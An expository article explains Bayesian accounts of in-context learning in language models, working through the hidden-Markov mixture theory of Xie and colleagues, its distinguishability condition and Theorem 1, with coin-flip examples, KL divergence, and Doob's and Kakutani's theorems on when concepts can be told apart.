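# Concept distinguishability in Bayesian theories of in-context learning

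## In-context learning as Bayesian inference: which concept, and what comes next

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to improve at a task because its prompt contains examples of the task, while the model's weights stay fixed. The prompt is the text that a user supplies, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, and in ordinary training an optimiser adjusts them over a huge body of text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the common name for this older kind of learning, "in-weights". Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) observe in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that large pretrained models generalise from small amounts of data in the prompt.

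*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a standard example. The three lines of the prompt are "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigns the highest probability to "Polish", even though the prompt doesn't include an instruction to give nationalities and "a physicist" would be just as grammatical.

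Their explanation begins with the training text. Suppose that behind each document there is a hidden variable, the concept, written θ, which fixes the distribution from which the document comes. One concept might be the style of Wikipedia biographies, which tend to run from name to nationality to occupation. To produce a document, draw a concept from a prior p(θ), which gives the share of documents that each concept accounts for, and then draw the text from that concept. The resulting distribution over text is a mixture:

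p(text) = Σ p(θ) p(text | θ), summed over all concepts θ.

To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the type of document from its opening sentences. On this account, in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has fitted the mixture exactly. This is a large idealisation, but it turns a question about neural networks into a question about what probability the mixture assigns to each possible next token, given the prompt.

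Other researchers use "concept" more loosely. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the word means the topic of a document in some papers and an internal representation of the task in others. They class the Bayesian account as a theory of "skill recognition", in which the model selects a pattern learned in training, and they treat learning a new pattern from the prompt alone as a separate ability.

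### A concept as a hidden Markov model

Xie and colleagues treat each concept as a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states that each emit a visible token. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state (the Markov assumption; see the textbook appendix *Hidden Markov Models*). Each state also has its own probabilities for which token it emits. A reader sees the tokens and has to guess the states.

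The appendix illustrates the chain with hot, cold and warm days. For prompts, three kinds of word make a handier example. Let the states be NAME, NATION and JOB, treat "Albert Einstein" as one token, and ignore the word "was". Under a "biography" concept the chances of moving from one state to the next might be these, with each row adding up to 1:

| From | to NAME | to NATION | to JOB |
|---|---|---|---|
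| NAME | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| NATION | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| JOB | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The states stay hidden because some tokens can come from more than one of them. For example, "Baker" can be a surname or a trade. Suppose NAME emits it with probability 0.01 and JOB with probability 0.05. Right after a nationality, the probability of moving to JOB and emitting "Baker" is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040, while the probability of moving to NAME and emitting it is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The odds are therefore 40 to 1 that "Baker" is a trade here rather than a surname.

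Suppose a "trade directory" concept has the same states and vocabulary as the biography concept and differs only in its first row, where a name leads to an occupation with probability 0.8 and to a nationality with probability 0.1. The steps from "Albert Einstein" to "German" and from "Mahatma Gandhi" to "Indian" are then each eight times as probable under the biography concept as under the directory. The joins between lines, such as the jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", have probability 0.1 under both concepts, so they cancel out of the comparison. After two examples, the prompt is 64 times as probable under the biography concept. The joins cancel only because the simple numbers in this example make them equal. Real concepts may give them different probabilities, which causes much of the later difficulty.

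Three states are enough to predict that a nationality comes next, but to predict "Polish", the state must also identify the person. In the synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues built to go with their theory, each hidden state pairs an entity (such as Einstein) with a property (such as nationality), and each pair corresponds to a table cell containing the token. The entity stays the same from one step to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the property follows the concept's own transition probabilities.

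### From likelihood to forecast

Bayes' rule converts such comparisons into probabilities for the concepts themselves:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the concept. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the data. If "biography" and "trade directory" start out equally probable, the posterior for "biography" after the two examples is 64/65, or about 0.985.

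To forecast the next token, average the concepts' forecasts by their posterior weights. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(next | data) = Σ p(next | data, θ) p(θ | data).

For the word after "Marie Curie was", the probability of a nationality comes to 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.1, or about 0.79.

Coins give a simpler example of the same inference. Coin A lands heads 75% of the time and coin B 25%. Someone picks one of them at random and keeps flipping it. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by three, and each tail divides them by three. After three heads and one tail, the odds are 9 to 1, the posterior for A is 0.9, and the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. After six heads and two tails, the odds are 81 to 1 and the predictive probability is 0.744, close to the 0.75 that someone who knew the coin was A would give. The posterior probability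 of one concept tends to 1 as data accumulate, which is called posterior concentration. Xie and colleagues derive in-context learning this way. If the posterior concentrates on θ*, the concept behind the prompt, the average of the concepts' forecasts approaches the forecast of θ* alone.

### Log loss and KL divergence

Researchers usually score forecasts like these by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A forecast of 0.70 for heads has a log loss of −ln 0.70 = 0.357 nats if the coin lands heads and −ln 0.30 = 1.204 nats if it lands tails. The sum of the log losses over a sequence is also the length of the code a compressor would need if it used the forecasts. Elmoznino and colleagues build on this identity, since the usual training objective for language models is such a sum.

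The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)], summed over all outcomes x.

For coin A against coin B, the KL divergence is 0.75 ln 3 + 0.25 ln(1/3) = 0.549 nats. This is the expected log-likelihood ratio per flip, so each flip of coin A adds an average of 0.549 nats to the log odds of A over B, and a hundred flips with exactly 75 heads give odds of about 7 × 10²³ to 1. It is also the expected excess log loss per flip from forecasting coin A with coin B's probabilities instead of the right ones. The earlier forecast of 0.70 has an expected excess loss of only 0.006 nats per flip.

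Xie and colleagues use both readings of KL divergence. In the proof of their main theorem, it measures how fast a prompt provides evidence against a wrong concept. When the prompt can't rule out some wrong concepts, they use it to bound the error those concepts can cause. A smaller divergence makes a wrong concept harder to rule out, but also makes its predictions less harmful. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution, so if independent flips can never rule out a rival coin, using the rival's probabilities to forecast those flips doesn't make the forecasts any worse.

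### Which coin is it, and what will it do next?

Someone watching the flips might want to know which coin is on the table, or might only want to bet on the next flip. With coins A and B the distinction hardly matters, because enough flips settle both. Replace B, though, with a second coin that also lands heads 75% of the time, and call it A′. Every likelihood ratio is now 1, whatever happens:

p(A | data) = ½ for ever, while p(heads | data) = ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.75.

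The forecast is perfect from the first flip, even though nobody will ever learn which coin it is. Good prediction therefore doesn't require identifying the concept. Identification is enough, though, if the true concept is among the candidates, because a single correct term then takes all the weight in the average.

In a less artificial, intermediate case, the coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, with all values equally probable at the start. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) works through this model. After k heads in n flips, the posterior is a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the possible biases, and with the flat prior the forecast probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Seventy-five heads in a hundred flips give a forecast of 0.745. The curve still has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and no single bias ever has a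 posterior probability above zero. But as flips accumulate, the posterior concentrates in an ever smaller neighbourhood of the true bias, which is enough for good forecasts.

We can observe only a trained language model's forecasts. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that in-context learning usually works with the posterior predictive directly, whereas a Bayesian statistician first specifies a prior and a likelihood. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict coin flips. Each answer was a single probability of heads, which many different posteriors over the coin's bias would produce. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model has settled on a concept.

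The forecasts are only roughly Bayesian. Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested started out biased towards heads and moved towards the true rate as the prompt included more flips, but that even a hundred flips were not enough for the models to reach it. When they switched the coin's bias halfway through a sequence, a Bayesian rule that gradually discounts old flips fitted the models better than the standard rule. Under the discounting rule, the posterior never concentrates on one bias because the effective sample stops growing. If each new flip reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the forecast never rests on more than the equivalent of ten flips, however long the prompt. Samanta and colleagues found the opposite error in larger models, whose forecasts moved towards 0 or 1 while the correct posterior predictive stayed moderate.

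Some experiments test whether models can state the concept. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a rule about attributes with low, medium or high values, and checked that the examples left only one possible rule. The models labelled new cases with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83, against 0.5 for guessing. When asked to state the rule, they were right in at most 6% of cases and typically listed nearly every attribute as relevant. This shows that accuracy at labelling and accuracy at stating the rule can differ widely even when the data determine the answer. I would not read it as a clean case of prediction without identification, because a model that can't state a rule may still use something like it, and because a predictor that had the rule would have scored 1.0 on the new cases.

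Theories of in-context learning differ in whether they guarantee that the model identifies the prompt's concept or that it predicts the next token correctly. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction is correct by showing that the posterior identifies the concept, θ*. Their proof needs a distinguishability condition, which requires the KL divergence per example between θ* and every other concept to exceed a fixed error term. Solomonoff induction, which predicts by averaging over every computable hypothesis, needs no such condition, although many of its hypotheses describe the same distribution. This section covers what must be true of concepts and prompts for the posterior to identify the concept, and how many of those assumptions can be dropped if the goal is only to predict the next token.

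## The hidden-Markov mixture account and its distinguishability condition

The jumps between lines of a prompt, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", would be unusual in a real document. The standard theorem on posterior concentration, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, doesn't apply here because it typically assumes that observations are independent or come from the model's own distribution, and under the mixture a prompt's examples are neither. Xie and colleagues instead prove that the posterior settles on the right concept, θ*, despite these jumps if every other concept differs from it by more than an explicit number of nats per example.

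### Documents and prompts

Two distributions appear in the theory. Documents come from the pretraining distribution, p, which is the mixture of hidden Markov models described above. Each document is T tokens long, and the concepts share one set of hidden states, H, and differ in the probabilities of moving between them. Prompts come from a different distribution, p_prompt. To produce one example for a prompt:

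1. Draw a first hidden state from a start distribution that belongs to the prompt and not to any concept.
2. Run the chain from that state with the transition probabilities of θ* until it has emitted k tokens.
3. Add a delimiter, such as a line break.

Do this n times, independently, and then append a test input, which is an example without its last token. In each example the first k − 1 tokens are the input x and the kth is the output y. For "Albert Einstein" followed by "German", with "was" left out as before, k is 2. The whole prompt is

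x₁, y₁, delimiter, x₂, y₂, delimiter, …, xₙ, yₙ, delimiter, x_test.

Every example has the same length k, a simplification that Xie and colleagues leave for others to remove.

The concept and the start distribution together define the task, so the same θ* can underlie several tasks. Under the biography concept, for example, a chain that starts at a name tends to produce a nationality next, and one that starts at a nationality tends to produce an occupation.

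S_n denotes the n examples with their delimiters. The idealised language model, which has fitted p exactly, gives each possible answer the probability p(y | S_n, x_test), and its prediction, f_n, is the most probable answer. The true answer comes from p_prompt(y | x_test). This distribution doesn't depend on S_n, because the examples are independent once θ* is fixed. The theorem compares the model with a predictor that already knows θ* and the start distribution, and so can ignore the examples and use only the test input.

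### The assumptions

Under Assumption 1, every hidden state in some subset D emits the delimiter with probability 1, and no state outside D ever emits it, whatever the concept. A delimiter in the prompt therefore shows that the hidden state at that position is in D, but not which state in D it is. The proof uses this to split the prompt into examples.

Assumption 2 limits how far the delimiters can favour a wrong concept. The probability of moving from any state to any given delimiter state is above c₁ > 0 under θ* and below c₂ under every other concept. At the start of a document, each delimiter state has a probability between c₃ and c₄. Xie and colleagues want to exclude delimiters that look like part of an input, and have in mind ones that can appear in many contexts, such as a line break. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) restate the assumption, also requiring c₂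 < 1, and explain that the two delimiter assumptions exclude degenerate cases such as a deterministic chain.

Even given θ*, a model would have to infer the hidden state at the start of the test example. In the prompt, that state is drawn from the prompt's start distribution. Under p, it is drawn from θ*'s distribution over the states that follow a delimiter. Assumption 3 requires the total variation distance between these two distributions to be less than Δ/4. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and Δ is the gap in p_prompt(y | x_test) between the best answer and the runner-up. If "Polish" has probability 0.6 and the next answer 0.3, then Δ is 0.3 and the distance must be below 0.075. The bound is meant to ensure that each answer's probability changes by less than Δ/2, so the runner-up can't overtake the best answer.

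The tolerance in Assumption 3 is too loose for rare test inputs. The proof compares the joint probabilities of input and answer, whose gap is only Δ times the probability of the input. Suppose that the prompt starts in state A 2% of the time and otherwise in state B, that A and B lead to different answers, and that the test input is a hundred times as probable from A as from B. Given the input, A is then the more likely start, with probability 0.67. If, under θ*, A follows a delimiter only 0.5% of the time, A's probability given the same input is 0.33 and the best answer changes, although the two start distributions are just 0.015 apart and Assumption 3 allows 0.086. Multiplying the tolerance by the probability of the test input would fix this step. The problem does not affect the inference of θ*, which does not use Assumption 3. Xie and colleagues also say that the prompts in their synthetic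 dataset may not satisfy the assumption, and that in-context learning worked there anyway.

Assumption 4 is that the model is well specified, meaning that θ* belongs to Θ, the family of concepts in the mixture. If θ* were missing from Θ, the average over concepts would contain no correct term for the posterior to concentrate on.

The rest are regularity conditions, which Xie and colleagues group as Assumption 5. Under θ*, every transition between hidden states has probability above c₅, every state starts a document with probability at least c₈, and every token has at least one state that emits it with probability above c₆, where all three constants are positive. The prior covers all of Θ and is bounded above. These conditions mainly ensure that the prompt has some probability under θ*. In the biography table, the step from NATION to NAME has probability 0.1. If it were 0, the first jump from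 "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" would make the likelihood of the biography concept zero, and it would stay zero however many examples followed.

### One number for each rival concept

The forecast is again the posterior predictive, in which each concept's weight is proportional to p(S_n, x_test | θ) p(θ). Dividing all the weights by p(S_n, x_test | θ*) doesn't alter which answer comes out on top, so

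p(y | S_n, x_test) ∝ Σ p(y | S_n, x_test, θ) exp(n r_n(θ)) p(θ),

where

r_n(θ) = (1/n) ln [ p(S_n, x_test | θ) / p(S_n, x_test | θ*) ].

Here r_n(θ) is the log-likelihood ratio of a rival concept θ against θ*, averaged over the examples. For θ* it is 0, so the factor exp(n r_n) is 1. If r_n(θ) tends to a negative number for a rival, the rival's factor shrinks exponentially in n and its share of the average over concepts vanishes. The posterior therefore concentrates on θ* if r_n(θ) has a negative limit for every other θ.

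The likelihood of a sequence of coin flips is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of independent terms and the law of large numbers gives the limit. This argument doesn't apply directly to a prompt, because the prompt's likelihood under θ is not a product over its examples. The examples were drawn independently, but p models the prompt as one continuous document, in which the hidden state at the end of one line influences the delimiter state, which influences the next line.

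Xie and colleagues get an approximate product by cutting at the delimiters. Write O_i for the ith example. By Assumption 1 and the Markov property, everything before the delimiter can affect O_i only through the identity of the delimiter state d:

p(delimiter, O_i | earlier examples, θ) = Σ p(O_i | d, θ) p(d | earlier examples, θ), summed over d in D.

They want to replace the right-hand side by p(O_i | θ), the probability that θ gives to the example at the start of a fresh document. By Assumption 2, the factor p(d | earlier examples, θ) is below c₂ for a rival and above c₁ for θ*, so replacing it with those constants raises the log ratio by at most ln(c₂/c₁). They then use Bayes' rule to rewrite the transition from d to the example's first state, which puts p(d | θ) in the denominator. That probability lies between c₃ and c₄, and this step adds ln(c₄/c₃) and a second ln(c₂/c₁).

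The second ln(c₂/c₁) is the least tidy part of the derivation because Assumption 2 bounds the probability of moving into a delimiter state, while the rewritten expression contains the probability that a delimiter state came just before a given state. These probabilities are equal if the chain looks the same run forwards or backwards, but can differ otherwise. A careful derivation might therefore need another constant, though the penalty per example would still be fixed.

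After both replacements,

r_n(θ) ≤ (1/n) Σ ln [ p(O_i | θ) / p(O_i | θ*) ] + 2 ln(c₂/c₁) + ln(c₄/c₃) + (1/n) ln(1/c₇).

Xie and colleagues build the constant c₇ from c₅, c₆ and k as a lower bound on the probability of the test input under θ*. The test input occurs only once, so its term disappears as n grows, but the delimiter terms remain because each new example adds another delimiter.

What remains is a sum over the examples, which really are independent under p_prompt, so the law of large numbers now applies. The average tends to the expected value of ln [p(O | θ) / p(O | θ*)] for an example O from the prompt distribution. Adding and subtracting ln p_prompt(O) turns this expectation into a difference of two KL divergences:

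KL(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ*)) − KL(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ)).

The first divergence measures how much the prompt's examples differ from the openings of θ*'s own documents. Both use the transitions of θ*, so they can differ only in the distribution of the first hidden state. Since θ* gives every state a starting probability of at least c₈, no example can be more than 1/c₈ times as probable in a prompt as under θ*, and the divergence is at most ln(1/c₈). The second divergence measures how much the examples differ from the openings of the rival's documents. The log-probability of k tokens is a sum of k conditional log-probabilities, so this divergence is also a sum of k terms, one per token.

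### Condition 1

For the jth token of an example, Xie and colleagues define

KL_j(θ*‖θ) = E[ KL( p_prompt(O[j] | O[1:j−1]) ‖ p(O[j] | O[1:j−1], θ) ) ],

where O[j] is the jth token, O[1:j−1] stands for the tokens before it, and the expectation is over those earlier tokens as they occur in prompts. The two error terms are

ε_start = ln(1/c₈),

ε_delim = 2(ln c₂ − ln c₁) + ln c₄ − ln c₃.

Condition 1 calls θ* distinguishable if, for every θ in Θ other than θ*,

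Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, summed over j from 1 to k.

By the derivation above, the limit of r_n(θ) is less than ε_start + ε_delim − Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ). Condition 1 makes that bound negative for every concept θ other than θ*. A post from the Stanford AI Lab explains that transitions inside the examples carry a signal about the concept, transitions between examples add noise, and in-context learning succeeds if the signal is greater. The noise exists because prompts join independent examples in a way that documents don't, and it produces the mismatch terms ε_start and ε_delim.

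The condition sums the divergences over all k tokens, inputs as well as outputs, and does not require the output token to contribute. Two concepts can therefore agree completely on how names map to nationalities and still be distinguishable, if they differ enough in which names appear or in how the input is worded.

KL_j(θ*‖θ) compares the rival with the prompt distribution, although the notation suggests a comparison with θ* itself. The prompt distribution and θ* have the same transitions from the second token on, but the prompt's first token depends on its own start distribution. Suppose that all examples start with a name, that each token reveals its state, and that documents start at NAME, NATION or JOB equally often under every concept. Then KL_1 is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, for every concept, including θ*, so it can't help to tell concepts apart. The ε_start term cancels it, since c₈ is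 1/3 here and ln(1/c₈) is also ln 3.

Xie and colleagues write both error terms with a superscript θ, but their definitions make the threshold the same for every rival, because one c₂ bounds all the rivals and c₈ refers only to θ*. ε_delim can be negative. If transitions to a delimiter are always more probable under θ* than under any rival, c₂ can be smaller than c₁, and the delimiters become evidence for θ*.

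ε_start has a floor. The starting probabilities under θ* add up to 1 over all hidden states, so the smallest of them can't exceed 1 divided by the number of states. With 100 hidden states ε_start is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and with a million it is at least 13.8. A richer hidden Markov model therefore needs more evidence per example before the theorem applies, although the requirement grows only with the logarithm of its size.

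Other theories have borrowed the condition in simpler forms. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires the KL divergence between any two tasks over their first l tokens to exceed ln(1/(ε_r ε_d)), where ε_r is a lower bound on how often the delimiter appears and ε_d is a lower bound on the probability of moving to a task's initial state. If both are 0.1, the threshold is ln 100 again. This version covers every pair of tasks, so it guarantees that a prompt about any of them works, whereas Condition 1 applies to one θ* at a time. If concept A is far from B and C but B and C nearly coincide, prompts drawn from A can satisfy Condition 1 even though prompts drawn from B do not.

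### Theorem 1 and what it calls optimal

Theorem 1 states that if Assumptions 1 to 5 and Condition 1 hold, then as n tends to infinity

argmax p(y | S_n, x_test) → argmax p_prompt(y | x_test),

where argmax means the answer y with the highest probability. The proof combines two results. Condition 1 removes every term of the average except the one for θ*. Assumption 3 then ensures that the remaining term has the same top answer as the prompt distribution.

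It follows that f_n reaches the lowest possible 0-1 risk, where the 0-1 risk of a predictor is the probability that its answer is wrong. The lowest possible risk need not be zero. If, given the name in the test input, the answer is "Polish" with probability 0.6 and "French" with probability 0.3, then even someone who knows θ* can do no better than always answer "Polish", which is wrong 40% of the time. "Optimal" in the theorem means matching that person's error rate.

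Even when the posterior puts all its weight on the right concept, θ*, the theorem doesn't guarantee the right probabilities. The model's forecast is then that of θ* after a delimiter, which can differ from p_prompt(y | x_test) as long as the top answer stays the same. A model that gave "Polish" 0.5 and "French" 0.4 would have the same 0-1 risk in this example as one that gave the correct 0.6 and 0.3, but a higher expected log loss.

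The theorem also doesn't specify how many examples are enough. Reizinger and colleagues interpret it to mean that the model gives the right answer once the number of examples passes some threshold n₀. The proof shows that n₀ exists for a given problem but contains no formula for it. Wakayama and Suzuki's later paper, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), has a more specific result for finite prompts, though in a different setting. They find that the uncertainty due to the mixture of tasks vanishes exponentially fast, within a few examples.

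The proof also assumes that θ* has positive prior probability, as it would in a finite list of concepts. When concepts vary continuously, no single concept has positive probability and some concepts lie arbitrarily close to θ*, so Condition 1 fails. Xie and colleagues cover this case in Theorems 2 and 3, which bound the error without requiring every other concept to be distinguishable from θ*.

### A worked threshold

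The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any measured model.

| Constant | What it bounds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | probability of moving to a delimiter state under θ*, from below | 0.05 |
| c₂ | the same probability under any rival, from above | 0.1 |
| c₃ | probability that a document starts in a delimiter state, from below | 0.05 |
| c₄ | the same probability, from above | 0.1 |
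| c₈ | probability of any starting state under θ*, from below | 0.05 |

Both c₂/c₁ and c₄/c₃ are 2, so ε_delim is 3 ln 2, or 2.079 nats. ε_start is ln 20, or 2.996 nats. The threshold is their sum, about 5.075 nats per example.

Suppose the closest rival differs from θ* by 0.6 nats per token. Eight tokens provide 4.8 nats of evidence, less than the 5.075 nats of possible error that each example adds, while nine provide 5.4. Examples therefore need at least nine tokens for Theorem 1 to apply. Adding more eight-token examples doesn't help, because each one adds more possible error than evidence.

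With nine-token examples the margin is 0.325 nats per example, so in the long run the odds of the rival against θ* fall by a factor of at least 1.38 with each example. If the one-off term from the test input is 20 nats, or 2.5 for each of its eight tokens, the bound on the rival's odds takes about 62 examples to fall below 1, ignoring chance fluctuations. With twelve-token examples the margin rises to 2.125 nats, and 13 examples are enough even though the longer test input raises the one-off term to 27.5 nats. The actual posterior may move much faster than the bound.

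Few concepts differ by the same amount at every token. The biography and trade-directory concepts differ only in the row for NAME, and each step out of that state adds 0.7 ln 8, or 1.46 nats, on average. In a two-token example such as "Albert Einstein" and "German", this step and the 1.10 nats from the first token add up to 2.55 nats, about half of the threshold. Continuing the example from a nationality to an occupation adds nothing, because both concepts assign that step the same probabilities. A longer example makes the concepts easier to distinguish only if the extra tokens come from parts of the chain where they differ.

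### Sufficient, and against every rival

Condition 1 is sufficient for the conclusion of Theorem 1. Xie and colleagues don't show that it is necessary, and their proof couldn't show this because it only bounds r_n(θ) from above. If the upper bound is positive, the true limit may still be negative.

Condition 1 is clearly stronger than necessary in some cases. Suppose that there is one delimiter state, that all concepts move to it with the same probability from every state, and that after a delimiter each concept starts again exactly as it starts a new document. Suppose also that the prompt's start distribution is that of θ*. Then the prompt's likelihood is a product over examples, the joins contribute the same factor under every concept, and r_n(θ) tends to −Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ). Any positive divergence eventually rules the rival out, but with 20 hidden states Condition 1 would still require at least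 ln 20, or 3.0 nats, per example. The earlier comparison of the biography and directory concepts was similar, since the joins cancelled and two short examples made the odds 64 to 1. In-context learning can therefore succeed on a prompt that fails Condition 1, although this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The condition is demanding because it must hold for every θ, so whether it holds depends only on the rival with the smallest total divergence. With the threshold of 5.075 nats, if every rival in the mixture differs from θ* by 0.6 nats per token, nine-token examples are long enough. Adding one concept that differs by only 0.1 nats per token raises the minimum length to 51 tokens.

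Condition 1 applies equally to a concept that accounts for one document in a billion and one that accounts for half of them, because the theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many examples, where any fixed prior odds become irrelevant. The prior does matter for a finite prompt. If it favours a rival over θ* by a thousand to one, the rival starts 6.9 nats ahead, and overcoming that takes about 21 more examples at a margin of 0.325 nats per example. An extremely rare rival that violates the condition would barely affect the forecast for a short prompt, but Theorem 1 doesn't apply while such a rival is in the mixture.

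## When two concepts can be told apart at all

Condition 1 requires more separation than the posterior would need if a prompt were simply a long passage from one concept. For such a passage, everything depends on the likelihood ratio

L_n = p(first n tokens | θ) / p(first n tokens | θ*),

where θ* produced the text and θ is a rival. With these two candidates and equal priors, the posterior probability of θ* is 1/(1 + L_n).

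When θ* generates the text, L_n converges to a finite limit with probability 1. This is because L_n is a non-negative supermartingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token is never more than its current value. The posterior probability of θ* therefore can't go to zero in the long run. Whether it goes to 1 depends on how the two concepts' laws differ, where the law of a concept is the distribution it gives to infinite sequences of tokens.

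If the laws are the same, L_n is 1 for every n and the posterior stays at the prior, as it did for the identical coins A and A′. Two different laws are mutually absolutely continuous if they assign probability zero to the same events. In that case, no feature of an infinite sequence can prove which concept produced it, and L_n tends to a positive number that depends on the sequence. Two laws are mutually singular if some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under θ* and probability 0 under θ. In that case, L_n tends to 0. If the KL rate is positive, the evidence for θ*, −ln L_n, grows in proportion to n, so L_n shrinks exponentially. Condition 1 is stronger because it sets a minimum for the evidence per example.

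The table gives an example of each case, with a fair coin as the true concept and a threshold of 0.1 nats per toss in the last row.

| Relation between the laws | Rival's probability of heads on toss t | Posterior probability of the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Same law | 1/2 | stays at the prior |
| Different, mutually absolutely continuous | 1/2 + 1/(4t) | settles strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Mutually singular | 1/2 + 1/(4√t) | tends to 1, here very slowly |
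| Positive KL rate | 0.6 (0.020 nats per toss) | tends to 1 exponentially |
| KL rate above the threshold | 0.75 (0.144 nats per toss) | tends to 1 exponentially |

The data come from the fair coin, so the last two rows differ only in how quickly evidence accumulates. Reaching five nats of evidence for the fair coin, or odds of 148 to 1, takes about 245 tosses against the 0.6 coin and 35 against the 0.75 coin. The threshold matters when the data depart from θ*, as prompts do.

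Some pairs of laws fall between the second and third rows. Suppose the true concept picks either a fair coin or a 0.75 coin at random and flips it repeatedly, while the rival always flips a fair coin. If the true concept picks the 0.75 coin, the data eventually rule out the rival. If it picks the fair coin, the odds settle at 2 to 1 in favour of the rival, which predicted a fair coin all along, and the true concept's posterior probability approaches one third.

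### Two coins that become more and more alike

Kakutani's theorem implies that if the tosses are independent and both coins can land either way on every toss, the two laws are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular. Which one holds depends on the product of the overlaps of the individual tosses, where the overlap of two distributions p and q is the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over the outcomes x. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and less than 1 otherwise. The laws are mutually absolutely continuous if the infinite product is above zero, and singular if it is zero.

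For a fair coin and one with heads probability 1/2 + a_t on toss t, the overlap is

½[√(1 + 2a_t) + √(1 − 2a_t)] ≈ 1 − a_t²/2.

An infinite product of such factors stays above zero exactly when the sum of the a_t² is finite.

With a_t = 1/(4t), the squares add up to π²/96, or about 0.103, so no number of tosses can tell the coins apart with certainty. The expected evidence from toss t is −½ ln(1 − 4a_t²), roughly 2a_t² nats, and the total over infinitely many tosses is ½ ln(π/2), about 0.23 nats. More than half of that comes from the first toss. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the fair coin converges to a value that depends on how the early tosses fell. Limits within one standard deviation of the mean log odds range from 0.39 to 0.71. Even after seeing the whole infinite sequence, an observer would guess the wrong coin at least a third of the time.

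With a_t = 1/(4√t), the squares are 1/(16t), and their sum diverges. The laws are therefore mutually singular, and the posterior probability of the fair coin tends to 1. But the expected evidence after n tosses is only about (ln n)/8 nats. A million tosses give an expected 1.8 nats, or odds of about 6 to 1, and reaching an expected five nats takes about 10¹⁷ tosses. The KL rate is zero, since (ln n)/(8n) tends to zero. In both cases the two coins' forecasts for the next toss converge, because a_t tends to zero.

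A guarantee that the posterior concentrates in the limit can therefore be useless in practice. Both coins are computable, so Solomonoff's universal mixture includes them and many similar pairs.

### Doob's theorem and long documents

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian with the right set of hypotheses nearly always finds the true one, with no condition on KL divergence. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof for independent observations. A concept θ is drawn from the prior, and observations X₁, X₂, … are then drawn independently from its distribution P_θ. The main assumption is identifiability, which here means that different values of θ give different distributions P_θ. Then, with probability 1, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the true θ tends to 1.

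The first part of the proof uses another martingale to show that, if both θ and the data come from the model, the posterior probability of any set of concepts converges to its probability given the entire infinite sequence. The second part shows that the infinite sequence determines θ. By the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of any event A equals P_θ(A), and identifiability ensures that any two different concepts assign different probabilities to at least one event on a countable list. No sequence can therefore have the long-run frequencies of two different concepts, so the limit in the first part must be 1 for sets that contain θ and 0 for the rest. Miller points out that the hardest step is the technical one of showing that the map from sequences to concepts is measurable.

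The second part also proves that any two different distributions for independent, identically distributed data are mutually singular over infinite sequences. The coins with shrinking biases don't contradict this result, because their tosses are not identically distributed. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) discusses the link between consistency and singularity, which it calls orthogonality.

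The tokens in a document from a hidden Markov model aren't independent, but the same argument works with the ergodic theorem in place of the law of large numbers. A process is stationary if each string has the same probability at every position. A stationary process is also ergodic if, with probability 1, the long-run frequency of every string in a single infinite sequence equals that probability. Two different stationary ergodic laws assign different probabilities to some finite string. With probability 1, the long-run frequency of that string matches the probability under whichever law generated the sequence, so the two laws are mutually singular.

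If each token reveals its state, steps from a name to a nationality make up 27% of all steps in a long document from the biography concept and 4% in one from the trade-directory concept, so a long document reveals its concept. The mixture of the two concepts is stationary if each starts in its stationary distribution, but it isn't ergodic, because the frequency of these steps depends on which concept the document came from.

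Singularity alone doesn't guarantee that two concepts can be told apart at a useful speed, as the second coin showed, but a stronger result holds for finite hidden Markov models. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) explains that the KL divergence between two such models is defined as a limit of log-likelihoods per observation. It credits Brian Leroux with the earlier result, for parametric models, that under suitable conditions this limit distinguishes the true law from every other. Two hidden Markov concepts that satisfy the conditions and have different laws therefore have a positive KL rate, so the slow cases in the middle of the table don't arise.

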